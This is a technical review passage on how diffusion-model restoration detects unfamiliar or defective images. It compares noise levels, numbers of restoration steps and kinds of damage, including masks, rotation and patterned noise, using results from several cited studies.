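The second term shrinks if the network is closer than $D_p$ to the unfamiliar data's own denoiser. This can happen when the network has learned to denoise edges and smooth surfaces in general, not only those in its training images. Such generalisation removes part of the signal used for detection.

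Training does little to prevent this, because the training loss depends only on the network's output for noisy familiar data. Where such data almost never fall, the output depends on the network's design and what it learned from other inputs. Suppose again that the familiar numbers are $-1$ and $+1$, and a tester adds very weak noise to the input 0.5. The Bayes denoiser returns $+1$, the nearer of the two familiar numbers. Its error is 0.25, compared with almost zero for familiar inputs, so an optimal denoiser would clearly distinguish this input from familiar ones when the noise is weak. But a trained network has almost never seen a weakly noisy number near 0.5. If it has learned to make only small changes when the noise is weak, it returns something close to 0.5, and its error is almost zero there too.

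## How much damage should be done, and in how many steps should it be repaired?

Weak noise makes a poor test if the network returns every input almost unchanged. Very strong noise is also a poor test because it destroys nearly everything in the input, so the model generates an image that has little to do with the original, even when the original resembles the training data.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Projection Regret*, found that models trained on CIFAR-10 restored images with the same information as the originals at the lowest noise levels and produced completely new images at the highest. At a level in between, the models kept the backgrounds of CIFAR-100 and SVHN images similar but changed their content, while they changed CIFAR-10 images less, which is the difference a detector depends on.

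In the earlier example, where the familiar numbers are $-1$ and $+1$, an ideal denoiser's squared error under weak noise is close to 1 for the unfamiliar input 0 and close to 0 for familiar inputs. Strong noise reverses the order. A bound that Javid and colleagues derive for two parallel sheets of data implies that the reversal always happens once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 0.78 times the distance between the sheets, a threshold of about 1.55 in this example. Restoring in many steps doesn't help against very strong noise, because the squared error then averages 2 for a familiar input and is always 1 for the unfamiliar one.

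In this example, an ideal denoiser would do best with weak noise. Real networks are less reliable with weak noise, so in practice the useful noise levels tend to be intermediate.

The middle range of noise levels depends on the data. When Graham and colleagues used a model trained on house numbers, restored house numbers still resembled the originals after noise up to $t = 500$ or 600. Photographs from CIFAR-10 and CelebA began to look different after $t = 100$, and by 400 they barely resembled the originals. Above roughly 700, the outputs looked more like images generated from scratch than restorations. The range probably shifts upwards for larger images, because a feature that covers many pixels stays visible through noise that would hide a small one.

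### A single noise level

The simplest detector uses one noise level for every input. In *AnoDDPM* (2022), Wyatt, Leach and colleagues built one to locate tumours in brain scans. They trained a diffusion model on healthy scans, then added noise to each test scan up to timestep 250 of 1,000 and removed it step by step. They marked every pixel where the squared difference between the original and restored scans exceeded 0.5. Restoring a scan from timestep 250 takes a quarter of the steps needed to generate an image from pure noise.

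The level of 250 was a compromise chosen by grid search. When every level from 1 to 1,000 was tried on two patients with large tumours, the best level differed greatly between them, so the right level depends on more than the size of the abnormality. At 750, with Gaussian noise, the model returned a completely different image.

*RDDPM* (2025) still uses the default of adding noise for 25 per cent of the training steps, but this is not a safe choice for every kind of image. When *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024) applied the detector of Wyatt and colleagues to ultrasound, it achieved its best AUROC, 0.708, at $t = 50$, using patterned noise instead of Gaussian noise.

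The best noise level also depends on the distance used to measure restoration error. Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, trained models on satellite images of Germany and Louisiana taken before floods. They then used their own multi-step restoration method to recognise images that showed flooding and, as a separate task, to tell any image taken after the flood from those taken before it. With mean squared error, weak noise was best for recognising flooding and medium noise for telling before from after. With the perceptual distance LPIPS, the reverse was true. They suggest that a flooded patch changes the perceptual distance only slightly, so stronger noise is needed to detect it.

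Picking the noise level that gives the best detection result requires examples of the abnormality. Choosing the width of an autoencoder's narrow layer presents the same difficulty, but noise levels are easier to compare because the same trained network can be run at each level, while each new width requires training a new network.

### Restoring from a hundred noise levels

Graham and colleagues use that advantage to avoid the choice. Their detector, DDPM-OOD, restores every image from noise levels across the whole range:

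1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, at $t = 10, 20, \ldots, 1000$.
2. Restore each copy completely. Removing the noise one timestep at a time would take $10 + 20 + \cdots + 1000 = 50{,}500$ evaluations of the network. A faster sampler called PLMS visits only every tenth timestep, which brings the total down to $1 + 2 + \cdots + 100 = 5{,}050$.
3. Measure the mean squared error and the LPIPS distance between the original and each restored copy. This gives 200 distances.
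4. Convert each distance to a Z-score against held-out familiar images, separately for each noise level and each kind of distance.
5. Average the 200 Z-scores.

The Z-scores stop errors at high noise levels from dominating the average. Suppose familiar images have a mean error of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.002 at a low noise level, and a mean of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05 at a high one. A test image with errors of 0.016 and 0.21 exceeds the familiar mean by 0.006 at the low level and 0.010 at the high level. Its Z-scores are 3 and 0.2, so the average of 1.6 mostly reflects the low level, where the image is unusual.

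Le Bellier and Audebert also averaged over a range of noise levels, but they weighted the squared errors by fixed functions of the noise level. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.76 across their satellite tasks and was usually lower than when they restored from one well-chosen level. They suspect the errors behave too differently across the range for a plain average to work.

Graham and colleagues also tried combining the 200 distances with two methods that learn the distribution of scores on in-distribution data. Simple averaging did better on nearly every pair of datasets. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, averaging had an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.568 and 0.558 for the learned methods, which may have overfitted to noisy scores.

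The table gives their 2022 results for six of fifteen pairs, with the familiar set named first. The other nine pairs include mirrored and upside-down versions of the familiar images. The single-level detector is a version of Wyatt and colleagues' detector that uses Gaussian noise and restores once from $t = 250$.

| Pair | Plain autoencoder | One level, squared error | 100 levels, squared error | 100 levels, both distances |
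|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing / handwritten digits | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.802 | 0.863 | 0.990 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.027 | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Mean of all 15 pairs | 0.540 | 0.668 | 0.717 | 0.795 |

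For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, almost all of the full detector's gain over a single noise level came from adding the perceptual distance. With squared error alone, the AUROC was 0.378 with one noise level and 0.402 with a hundred. Adding the perceptual distance to the hundred levels raised it to 0.979. Over all fifteen pairs, moving from one level to a hundred raised the mean AUROC by about 0.05, and the perceptual distance added about 0.08. Part of the gain from more levels may come simply from averaging a hundred random restorations instead of relying on one.

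Results at a single noise level were unstable, as expected. Raising the level from 250 to 500 improved the result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.378 to 0.510 but lowered it for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.904 to 0.748.

The full detector also had clear weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, its AUROC was 0.685, lower than the plain autoencoder's. On mirrored images it scored 0.505 for CIFAR-10 and 0.503 for CelebA, but these scores give little reason to fault the detector, since a mirrored photograph of a dog or a face is about as plausible as the original. Mirrored house numbers are a fairer test because many digits look wrong in a mirror, and the detector's AUROC on them was only 0.616. For upside-down house numbers it was 0.582, compared with 0.933 for upside-down faces. Later reruns of the detector gave somewhat different figures.

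The method can use fewer starting levels with little loss in performance. Using 25 levels instead of 100 lowered the mean AUROC by about 0.006 and cut the number of evaluations to 1,225. Using 13 levels lowered it by about 0.015 and required 637 evaluations. With fewer than 13 levels, performance fell substantially.

Graham and colleagues also tried leaving out the strongest noise. When computation was limited, this was the better way to save it, on average across their small images, but the effect depended on the pair of datasets. When restorations started no higher than $t = 200$, the AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.697 for clothing against digits and from 0.685 to 0.456 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, but rose from 0.582 to 0.627 for upside-down house numbers. None of the lower limits improved the mean AUROC, which gives some support for covering the whole range of noise when the unfamiliar data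 could be anything.

### What each step leaves behind

The number of steps affects the result as well as the computing time. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) calculates how much of a defect remains in an image after several steps of restoration. It is applied to factory inspection, where a model trained on flawless products restores a photograph, and the differences between the restored image and the original should show where the defect is. Any part of the defect that remains after restoration is missing from those differences.

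The analysis covers first-order deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise between steps. At step $k$ the sampler holds a partly restored image $x_k$, and the network predicts a clean image $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ from it. The sampler then moves part of the way towards that prediction. If $\sigma_k = \beta_k/\alpha_k$ is the strength of the noise relative to the remaining image, and $\rho_k = \sigma_{k+1}/\sigma_k$ is the fraction of it left after the step, then

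$$\frac{x_{k+1}}{\alpha_{k+1}} = \hat{x}^{(k)} + \rho_k\left(\frac{x_k}{\alpha_k} - \hat{x}^{(k)}\right).$$

Now treat the test image as a normal image plus a defect. Let $a_k$ be the amount of the defect in the sampler's current image and $\ell_k$ the amount in the network's prediction, both as fractions of the original defect. Subtracting the normal image from both sides and keeping only the component along the defect gives an exact recursion:

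$$a_{k+1} = \rho_k\, a_k + (1-\rho_k)\,\ell_k.$$

Suppose the whole defect is present at the start, so $a_0 = 1$, and the first step halves the noise, so $\rho_0 = 0.5$. Suppose also that the network's first prediction is perfect and contains no trace of the defect, so $\ell_0 = 0$. Then

$$a_1 = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

The sampler has moved only halfway to the perfect prediction, so half the defect remains. The network makes its next prediction from this half-repaired image. If that prediction is the last and keeps 80 per cent of the remaining defect, the final image contains 40 per cent of the original defect, whereas stopping after the first prediction would have left none.

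Zhang calls the ratio $r_k = \ell_k/a_k$ the *retention*, meaning the share of the defect that the network keeps when it makes a prediction. With $a_0 = 1$, the share left after $K$ steps is

$$L_K = r_{K-1}\prod_{j=0}^{K-2}\big[\rho_j + (1-\rho_j)\,r_j\big].$$

Each factor in the product is below 1 as long as the network removes some of the defect. Taking more steps can therefore leave more of the defect than taking one step, but only if retention rises above its first value along the way.

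It did rise in Zhang's measurements with DeCo-Diff, a detector that starts from the test image without adding noise and restores a compressed version of it in five steps. The 395 defects were artificial and pasted onto photographs of normal products. The table shows the median retention at each step. The bottom row is for normal detail, such as the particular grain in a piece of wood.

| Retention at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
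|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, on the images the sampler actually produced | 0.338 | 0.445 | 0.599 | 0.783 | 0.954 |
| Defect, on the images a perfect network would have produced | 0.338 | 0.427 | 0.517 | 0.568 | 0.783 |
| Normal detail, on the images the sampler actually produced | 0.839 | 0.883 | 0.927 | 0.971 | 0.991 |

The share of the defect that remained in the restored image was 0.338 after one step and 0.583 after five. For 1,220 real defects, the shares were 0.592 and 0.790. The figures for real defects are less certain because no undamaged version of the same object exists, so Zhang compared each defective image with the most similar normal one. If these figures are roughly right, the difference between the original image and its five-step restoration shows only about a fifth of a typical real defect.

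Most of the increase comes from *exposure bias*, a mismatch between training and use. During sampling, the network receives images made from its own earlier predictions, which, unlike the training images, still contain part of the defect. With the lower retention in the table's middle row, the recursion predicts that five steps would leave 0.390 of the defect. Exposure bias therefore accounts for 0.193 of the 0.583, or 79 per cent of the rise from one step to five.

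As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the recursion turns into a differential equation. The logarithm of $a$ falls at the rate $1 - r$ for each unit by which $\ln(1/\sigma)$ rises, which gives the *survival law*:

$$a_{\text{end}} = a_{\text{start}}\,\exp\left(-\int (1-r)\; d\ln\frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the noise falls to a tenth of its starting strength, a network with zero retention leaves 10% of the defect in the sampler's image. A constant retention of 0.5 leaves 32%, and 0.9 leaves 79%. At a given retention, each tenfold reduction in noise shrinks the defect by the same factor. The last steps remove very little because retention is close to 1 there.

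The law is useful because retention depended on the noise level and hardly at all on how many steps the sampler took to reach it. Zhang used only the five-step measurements to predict that 0.429, 0.539 and 0.603 of an artificial defect would remain after two, three and nine steps. The measured shares were 0.411, 0.535 and 0.605. The law also predicted the results of three other diffusion models to within about 0.02. In one of them, GLAD, the number of steps barely mattered, with 0.203 of the defect remaining after one step and 0.227 after 25.

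The law uses a measured retention to predict what remains, but it does not predict the retention itself. It overestimated the remainder by 0.03 to 0.09 when DeCo-Diff started from a lower noise level. Samplers that add fresh noise at each step carry over less of the defect. The quantities also require a normal version of the input for comparison, which is natural for a scratched tile but not for a house number given to a model of CIFAR-10.

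### Normal detail follows the same law

The derivation also holds when $a_k$ describes any other component of the image, including harmless detail that the network cannot infer from its surroundings. For detection, the restoration should remove the defect but keep this detail. Both survive weak noise, but strong noise removes them, because the network can then recover neither a scratch nor the exact grain of the wood around it.

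Changing the starting level or the number of steps changes the range of noise levels over which the law applies. If retention at each level stays the same, defects and normal detail become more or less likely to survive together. A shorter path can remove more of the scratch, but it also smooths the grain, which then shows up as a difference too.

Zhang measured this trade-off using pixel average precision on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products and materials in fifteen categories. Pixel average precision is 100 when every defective pixel scores higher than every normal one. Going from five steps to one lowered it by 21.8 points for carpet and 22.0 for leather, where the normal texture is full of detail, but raised it by 3.1 for metal grids, where the main problem was defects that survived the repair. Even using the correct answers to choose the best number of steps for each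 category raised the overall figure only from 76.8 to 77.4.

Training can improve the trade-off between removing defects and preserving normal detail. When Zhang trained DeCo-Diff further on images like those it processes in use, the share of artificial defects that remained fell from 0.583 to 0.454 with almost no extra error on normal detail, and precision rose to 78.6. Training directly on the sampler's own images removed more of the defects but also damaged normal detail, and precision was lower, at 77.8. Across six changes to the sampling path and four to the training, precision never exceeded 78.7.

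The full SurvAD detector therefore adds a second network that takes the original, the restored copy and their difference as input. It learns from artificial defects on normal images, preferably images the restoration model has not seen. This network and the extra training together raised precision in locating defects to 80.7 on MVTec AD, and from 57.5 to 60.0 on a second collection, VisA, and added less than 2 per cent to computing time. The AUROC for deciding whether an image contained any defect stayed the same, at 0.992 on MVTec AD and 0.961 on VisA. These results give no reason to expect an improvement in a detector that has to accept or reject whole images.

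### One step or many

One-step restoration needs one evaluation per noisy copy. On one graphics processor, Javid and colleagues timed a reduced version of DDPM-OOD, with 350 evaluations, at 3.62 seconds per image. At that rate, the full version's 5,050 evaluations would take nearly a minute, and five one-step restorations would take about a twentieth of a second. Liu and colleagues' mask-filling detector, which uses 10,000 evaluations, took 191 seconds. One-step restorations from different noise levels can also run in parallel, whereas the steps of a long restoration must run in order.

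For squared error, theory shows what the extra steps buy. Take an ideal sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. Its restored copy $x'$ is a random draw from the familiar images compatible with the noisy copy, and its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - x'\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - D_p(x_t)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(x \mid x_t)\big].$$

The average error after many-step repair is the one-step error plus the variance among the familiar images compatible with the damaged one. If the familiar data are numbers from $N(0,1)$ and the noise has variance 1, that added variance is always 0.5. Using many steps therefore raises the average error on familiar numbers from 0.5 to 1 and the average error at $x = 3$ from 2.5 to 3. The gap between them remains 2, while the error on each input becomes more random.

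When the familiar data are the numbers $-1$ and $+1$, the variance is largest for noisy copies near 0, where either number could be the original, so many-step restoration adds more error to the unfamiliar input 0 than to $-1$ or $+1$. Javid and colleagues prove that in their two-sheet case the variance is higher on average for unfamiliar data at every noise level between clean data and pure noise. Extra steps can therefore help only when the model is less certain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

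Using a perceptual distance is another reason to restore the image in more than one step. Choi and colleagues found that one-step restorations became blurry as the noise increased, and that LPIPS then separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 less well. Sharp restorations from an intermediate noise level gave the best results. With plain pixel distance, both kinds of restoration did poorly on CIFAR-100 and gave SVHN images lower errors than familiar ones.

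A sharp restoration can be fast. Choi and colleagues used a *consistency model*, a network trained to jump from any point on the denoising path directly to its end. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, their score had an AUROC of 0.761 with this network and 0.763 with an ordinary diffusion model that took many steps. Against SVHN, the figures were 0.990 and 0.986. One evaluation per restoration therefore gave most of the benefit of a finished image, though they warn that consistency models often produce poorer images, which might matter more at high resolution.

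On satellite images, the better approach depended on the task. The multi-step method of Le Bellier and Audebert adds no random noise. It runs the deterministic denoising path backwards from the clean image to a noisy one, then forwards again. A perfect numerical solver would return every input unchanged, so the error comes from taking a limited number of steps, usually 20. This method was better at recognising flooded images, with AUROCs of 0.836 in Germany and 0.869 in Louisiana using squared error, compared with 0.685 and 0.734 for one-step restoration. One-step restoration was better at telling the two regions apart. Using the better distance for each method, its AUROC was 0.863 for the model trained on Germany and 0.821 for the one trained on Louisiana, compared with 0.543 and 0.683 for the multi-step method. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that their models generalise well enough to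 restore images of another region when the noise is weak.

One-step squared error by itself can be a strong score or a very bad one. Javid and colleagues computed it at five low noise levels for their twelve pairs of image sets, and its mean AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.817 for DDPM-OOD. Its mean was lower only because of the three pairs in which SVHN was the unfamiliar set. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, for example, its AUROC against SVHN was 0.148. On the other nine pairs, the one-step score had a higher mean than DDPM-OOD, 0.847 compared with 0.778.

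## Which kind of damage works best?

Besides adding noise, researchers have damaged images by hiding patches, shrinking or rotating the image, removing its colour and pasting foreign textures onto it. A sensible choice is damage that removes something that would differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but leaves enough context for a model trained on familiar data to restore it.

A toy example shows both halves of the principle. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, each $-1$ or $+1$, that are equal in familiar pairs and opposite in unfamiliar ones. If the tester hides the second number, an ideal model fills in a copy of the first, so the squared error is 0 for familiar pairs and 4 for unfamiliar ones. If the tester hides both numbers, the model can only return the average, 0, for each, so the error is 2 for every pair. If the tester hides nothing, the model can copy its input, so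 the error is always 0.

We can split the error into difficulty and mismatch as before, because the split requires squared error and an optimal model but not Gaussian noise. Hiding one number creates a mismatch of 4 and no difficulty, while hiding both creates no mismatch and a difficulty of 2 for each kind of data.

The tester has to choose the damage without knowing how unfamiliar inputs will differ. *Attribute Restoration Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes conditions for choosing it. The damage should erase an attribute that familiar inputs share and that depends on their content. In unfamiliar inputs, the attribute should either be different or depend on different content. A simple operation should be enough to erase the attribute, without extra data or labels.

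### Colour and orientation

Orientation meets these conditions for many photographs. A car's wheels are nearly always at the bottom of the picture, so a network trained only on cars can use them to turn a rotated car upright, but it has learned no such cues for a frog.

Ye and colleagues built a detector that turns each image grey and rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network has to return the upright colour original without being told the angle. At test time, the detector tries all four rotations, divides each restoration error by the average error for that rotation on the training images, and averages the results.

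Restoration should fail on unfamiliar inputs, and handwritten digits show how it can. A nine turned upside down looks like a six. If the network has seen only sixes, it learns to return an upright six from any rotation, so it is likely to turn a nine into a six as well. Ye and colleagues found upright sixes grouped with upside-down nines in the network's internal features.

One experiment compared kinds of damage by retraining the same architecture for each one. It used one CIFAR-10 class as the familiar data and the other nine as unfamiliar, and repeated this for every class. With no damage, the mean AUROC was about 0.59. Removing colour raised it to 0.66, random rotation to 0.82, and the two together to 0.87. The gain from adding colour removal to rotation varied by class, from 0.003 to 0.098.

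Halving the resolution gave 0.58, no better than leaving the image intact. Ye and colleagues had expected this, because a network can fill in the missing pixels by interpolating between their neighbours, which works about as well for a frog as for a car.

Orientation is less useful if the familiar images have no right way up, or if the same cues show which way up the unfamiliar images are. Ye and colleagues argue that a poor choice of attribute does little harm, because the detector then performs like an ordinary autoencoder, and their result for halved resolution supports this. They recommend erasing several attributes to raise the chance that at least one is useful.

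The approach also worked on photographs of manufactured products, where the unfamiliar inputs are damaged objects instead of objects of another class. On MVTec AD, its mean AUROC for recognising defective images was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the plain autoencoder, and it scored higher than the autoencoder in 13 of the 15 categories.

### Lower resolution

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) nevertheless got the best results from lowering the resolution in *SR-OOD*. They either shrank each image or blacked out a rectangle in it, then had a network repair the damage. An encoder turns the damaged image into a code, and a pretrained image generator, held fixed, turns the code into a picture. They trained a separate version of the network for each kind of damage, plus one that reproduced intact images. The score was the perceptual distance between the original image and the output.

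| Familiar / unfamiliar | No damage | Rectangle blacked out | Lower resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.700 | 0.864 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN (scenes) | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 / iSUN (scenes) | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 / textures | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.927 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.998 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| CelebA / upside-down CelebA | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.902 |

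Several differences could explain why shrinking helped here and not in the experiment of Ye and colleagues. The unfamiliar images came from other datasets, so their fine detail probably differed more from that of the familiar images. The fixed generator makes unfamiliar content harder to reproduce, whereas the network Ye and colleagues used had direct connections from early to late layers, which make copying easier. The choice of distance also mattered, since replacing perceptual distance with squared error gave an AUROC of only 0.269 for lower resolution on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

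Sun and colleagues also chose the amount of damage by its AUROC on a separate validation set. Choosing it this way requires unfamiliar examples and gives the damaged versions an advantage over the undamaged one, which has no such setting to tune.

Upside-down faces are the exception in the table. Shrinking a face leaves its orientation visible, so the principle gives no reason to expect an improvement, and the AUROC fell. Damage made no consistent difference when the familiar images were of Pokémon. All three versions scored above 0.98 against SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the undamaged version was the best on two of the three datasets.

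Blacking out a rectangle clearly helped only when the out-of-distribution images were house numbers. Moving the rectangle's centre by four or eight pixels changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Hiding patches

Liu and colleagues got much better results from masks with a diffusion model. Their detector is called Lift, Map, Detect, because the damage "lifts" an image away from the images it resembles and the model "maps" it towards the familiar ones. It does not need a network trained on masks. An ordinary diffusion model can fill in missing regions as follows:

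1. Start with pure noise over the whole image.
2. Use the model to remove a little of the noise.
3. Add noise to the original image until it is as noisy as the model's current image, and copy its visible regions into that image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The visible regions always come from the original, so they guide what the model draws in the gaps.

The standard mask is a checkerboard that divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and hides every other square. In a 32-by-32 image, each square is 4 by 4 pixels. The next attempt hides the other squares, so every part of the image is hidden in one of the two attempts and a telltale feature cannot stay visible in both. The score is the median perceptual distance over ten attempts, by which point the gains from extra attempts had levelled off.

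Liu and colleagues tested the mask detector on twelve pairs of image sets, and its mean AUROC was 0.907. The best of seven other methods, which corrects a model's likelihood for how well an image compresses, averaged 0.833. With SVHN as the unfamiliar set, the mask detector scored 0.992 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 for one trained on CIFAR-100. On six pairs of sets showing handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing, it scored between 0.978 and 0.999.

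It was weaker with house numbers as the familiar set, scoring 0.914 against CIFAR-10 and 0.876 against CIFAR-100. A plain autoencoder scored about 0.98 on both. The near-OOD pairs were harder still, with scores of 0.607 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.568 for the reverse.

The same trained network can fill in any mask, so only the mask changes between the rows of this table.

| Mask | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Digits / Japanese characters |
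|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating checkerboard, 4 × 4 | 0.594 | 0.987 | 0.923 |
| Alternating checkerboard, 8 × 8 | 0.607 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Alternating checkerboard, 16 × 16 | 0.597 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Fixed checkerboard, 8 × 8 | 0.601 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| Random half of an 8 × 8 grid | 0.591 | 0.990 | 0.912 |
| One square in the centre | 0.570 | 0.978 | 0.479 |

The central square had the lowest AUROC on every pair, although it hides only a quarter of the image and the checkerboards hide half. The important factor seems to be the distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. In a 32-by-32 image, that distance is usually no more than two pixels with the standard checkerboard but can reach eight with the central square. If a large hole covers most of a digit, the model has too little information to restore it, and its errors on familiar digits become as large as those on Japanese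 characters.

Large holes caused no such trouble with faces. Liu and colleagues ran a small test with 100 photographs of faces and 100 of other things, all 256 pixels square, and restored each only once. The 8-by-8 checkerboard scored 0.991, and both the 4-by-4 checkerboard and the central square did slightly better. All faces have the same layout, so a model can draw a reasonable nose and mouth from the hair and chin. When the model filled a central hole in an unfamiliar image, it added face-like features. How much context a model needs to restore familiar inputs thus depends on how similar they are to each other.

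Liu and colleagues also replaced the masks with Gaussian noise at $t = 500$, keeping the same networks, number of attempts and distance. Masks did better in all three comparisons, scoring 0.607 to 0.600 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 0.992 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and 0.992 to 0.941 on clothing against digits. This is good evidence that masks can do slightly better than noise at a single level, but it doesn't show that they beat restoration from many noise levels.

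Masks can also help detection without a restoration score. In *masked image modelling*, a network learns internal features by filling in hidden patches. Li and colleagues (2023) use such features to detect unfamiliar images and do not measure restoration error, so their method gives no direct evidence on which mask makes the best restoration test. Features can carry information that a restoration score misses. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a detector using features from a pretrained network scored 0.806 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, while mask filling scored 0.607.

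### Noise with a pattern

Wyatt and colleagues explain that ordinary Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently, is poor at hiding large tumours. In natural images, coarse patterns such as broad light and dark areas are much stronger than fine ones. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so a moderate amount hides fine detail but leaves the broad areas easy to see. A large tumour therefore stays visible in the noisy copy, and the model restores it.

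The earlier one-number example can show the size of this effect. Suppose the number is the strength of one coarse pattern, with mean 0 and variance 100 in familiar images, and a tumour moves it to 30, three standard deviations from the mean. If the noise in this pattern has variance 1, the Bayes denoiser keeps 99 per cent of what it receives. The average squared error is then 1.07 with the tumour and 0.99 for familiar images, a difference of 8 per cent. If the noise has variance 100, the denoiser keeps half, and the errors are 250 with the tumour and 50 for familiar images.

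Gaussian noise strong enough to wipe out the coarse pattern would also wipe out the fine detail. Noise with coarse structure can be strong at large scales and weak at small ones.

Wyatt and colleagues used *simplex noise*, which computer-graphics artists use to generate landscapes. The algorithm for making it assigns random slopes to the corners of a grid of triangles and blends them into smooth hills and valleys. The team added six layers of this noise, from coarse to fine, each 0.8 times as strong as the one before.

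A diffusion model trained with simplex noise located tumours in 22 brain scans more accurately than one of the same design trained with Gaussian noise. The AUROC for picking out tumour pixels was 0.863 with simplex noise and 0.601 with Gaussian noise. The Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the marked area and the real tumour (1 is a perfect match), was 0.383 with simplex noise and 0.009 with Gaussian noise. Both models used the same starting level and error threshold, which may have suited one better, but the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

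However, the simplex model produced slightly poorer images and sometimes drew a ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, in a brain slice that should not contain one. The theory behind it is also weaker. *Patch2Loc* (2025) points out that the standard derivation of diffusion models relies on Gaussian noise and may not apply to simplex noise. Using simplex noise is still a practical way to train a denoiser at many strengths, but it lacks the link to likelihood described earlier.

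A simpler pattern worked even better in most tests. In *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) generated Gaussian noise on a 16-by-16 grid, enlarged it smoothly to the 128-by-128 size of the scan, and shifted it by a random amount. This produces soft blobs, each roughly eight pixels across. They compared this *coarse noise* with Gaussian and simplex noise in several detectors, retraining each design for each type of noise.

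The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every abnormal pixel scores higher than every normal one. The one-step diffusion detector compares the noise the model predicts with the noise the tester added.

| Detector and scans | Gaussian | Simplex | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder, MRI | 0.325 | 0.723 | 0.833 |
| One-step diffusion, MRI | 0.258 | 0.675 | 0.796 |
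| Many-step diffusion, MRI | 0.197 | 0.464 | 0.653 |
| Denoising autoencoder, CT | 0.233 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| One-step diffusion, CT | 0.098 | 0.432 | 0.629 |
| Many-step diffusion, CT | 0.312 | 0.623 | 0.573 |

Coarse and simplex noise both beat Gaussian noise by a wide margin in every row. The evidence that coarse noise is better than simplex noise is weaker, because Kascenas and colleagues tuned the coarse noise themselves but generated the simplex noise with Wyatt and colleagues' code. As a guide to the task's difficulty, simply marking the brightest pixels in one type of MRI image scored 0.798, slightly better than any of the diffusion results. Only the denoising autoencoder with coarse noise clearly beat that score.

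Patterned noise can improve detection even when it makes the restoration of healthy images worse. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, simplex noise, which is patterned, gave an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.638 for Gaussian noise. But the simplex model restored healthy scans less accurately and left visible traces of noise in them. Restoration accuracy on familiar data is therefore not enough to decide which damage to use.

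Graham and colleagues found that simplex noise made detection worse when the task was to accept or reject whole images, so their single-level detector uses Gaussian noise. They gave no figures or explanation. One possible reason is that healthy brains, like faces, share a layout, so a model can learn roughly what belongs where and replace a large missing structure. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no common layout, so noise that hides the broad shapes removes the context the model needs to restore even a familiar image.

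### Defects made for training

Unlike the other detectors, the denoising autoencoder in the comparison by Kascenas and colleagues receives noise only in training, as the original denoising autoencoders did. It then has to remove lesions from scans with no added noise. Kascenas and colleagues describe noise removal as a stand-in for the real task of removing abnormalities. On this view, coarse noise probably works well because its blobs look more like lesions than single-pixel noise does.

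To be useful, damage applied to an input at test time has to hide the evidence that the input is unfamiliar. If the damage is applied only during training, it instead has to resemble the abnormalities well enough for the network to treat both the same way.

*DRÆM* (Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj, 2021) applies this idea to surface inspection. According to *CSE* (2024), it creates artificial defects by using Perlin noise, an older relative of simplex noise, to generate irregular shapes and filling them with textures from a collection of photographs. One network learns to restore the damaged photograph to normal. A second network takes both the input and the restored version and marks the defective pixels, so the final score is learned rather than a fixed distance.

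Choosing which artificial defects to use means assuming something about what real ones look like. A pasted texture is a reasonable imitation of a stain but not of a bent wire or a missing part. *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024) explains in its description of this detector that a network can learn to recognise the artificial defects and then generalise poorly to real ones. Showing the second network both versions of the image is meant to reduce this problem, since the network can learn to look for differences between them instead of particular textures.

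*DSR* (Zavrtanik, 2022) also changes the defects. It creates them by altering the network's internal features, so they do not look like textures pasted from another collection. This makes their appearance harder for the restoration network to learn. In the examples shown, the restored images were more realistic than the earlier detector's, and the network could also repair objects that were bent out of shape.

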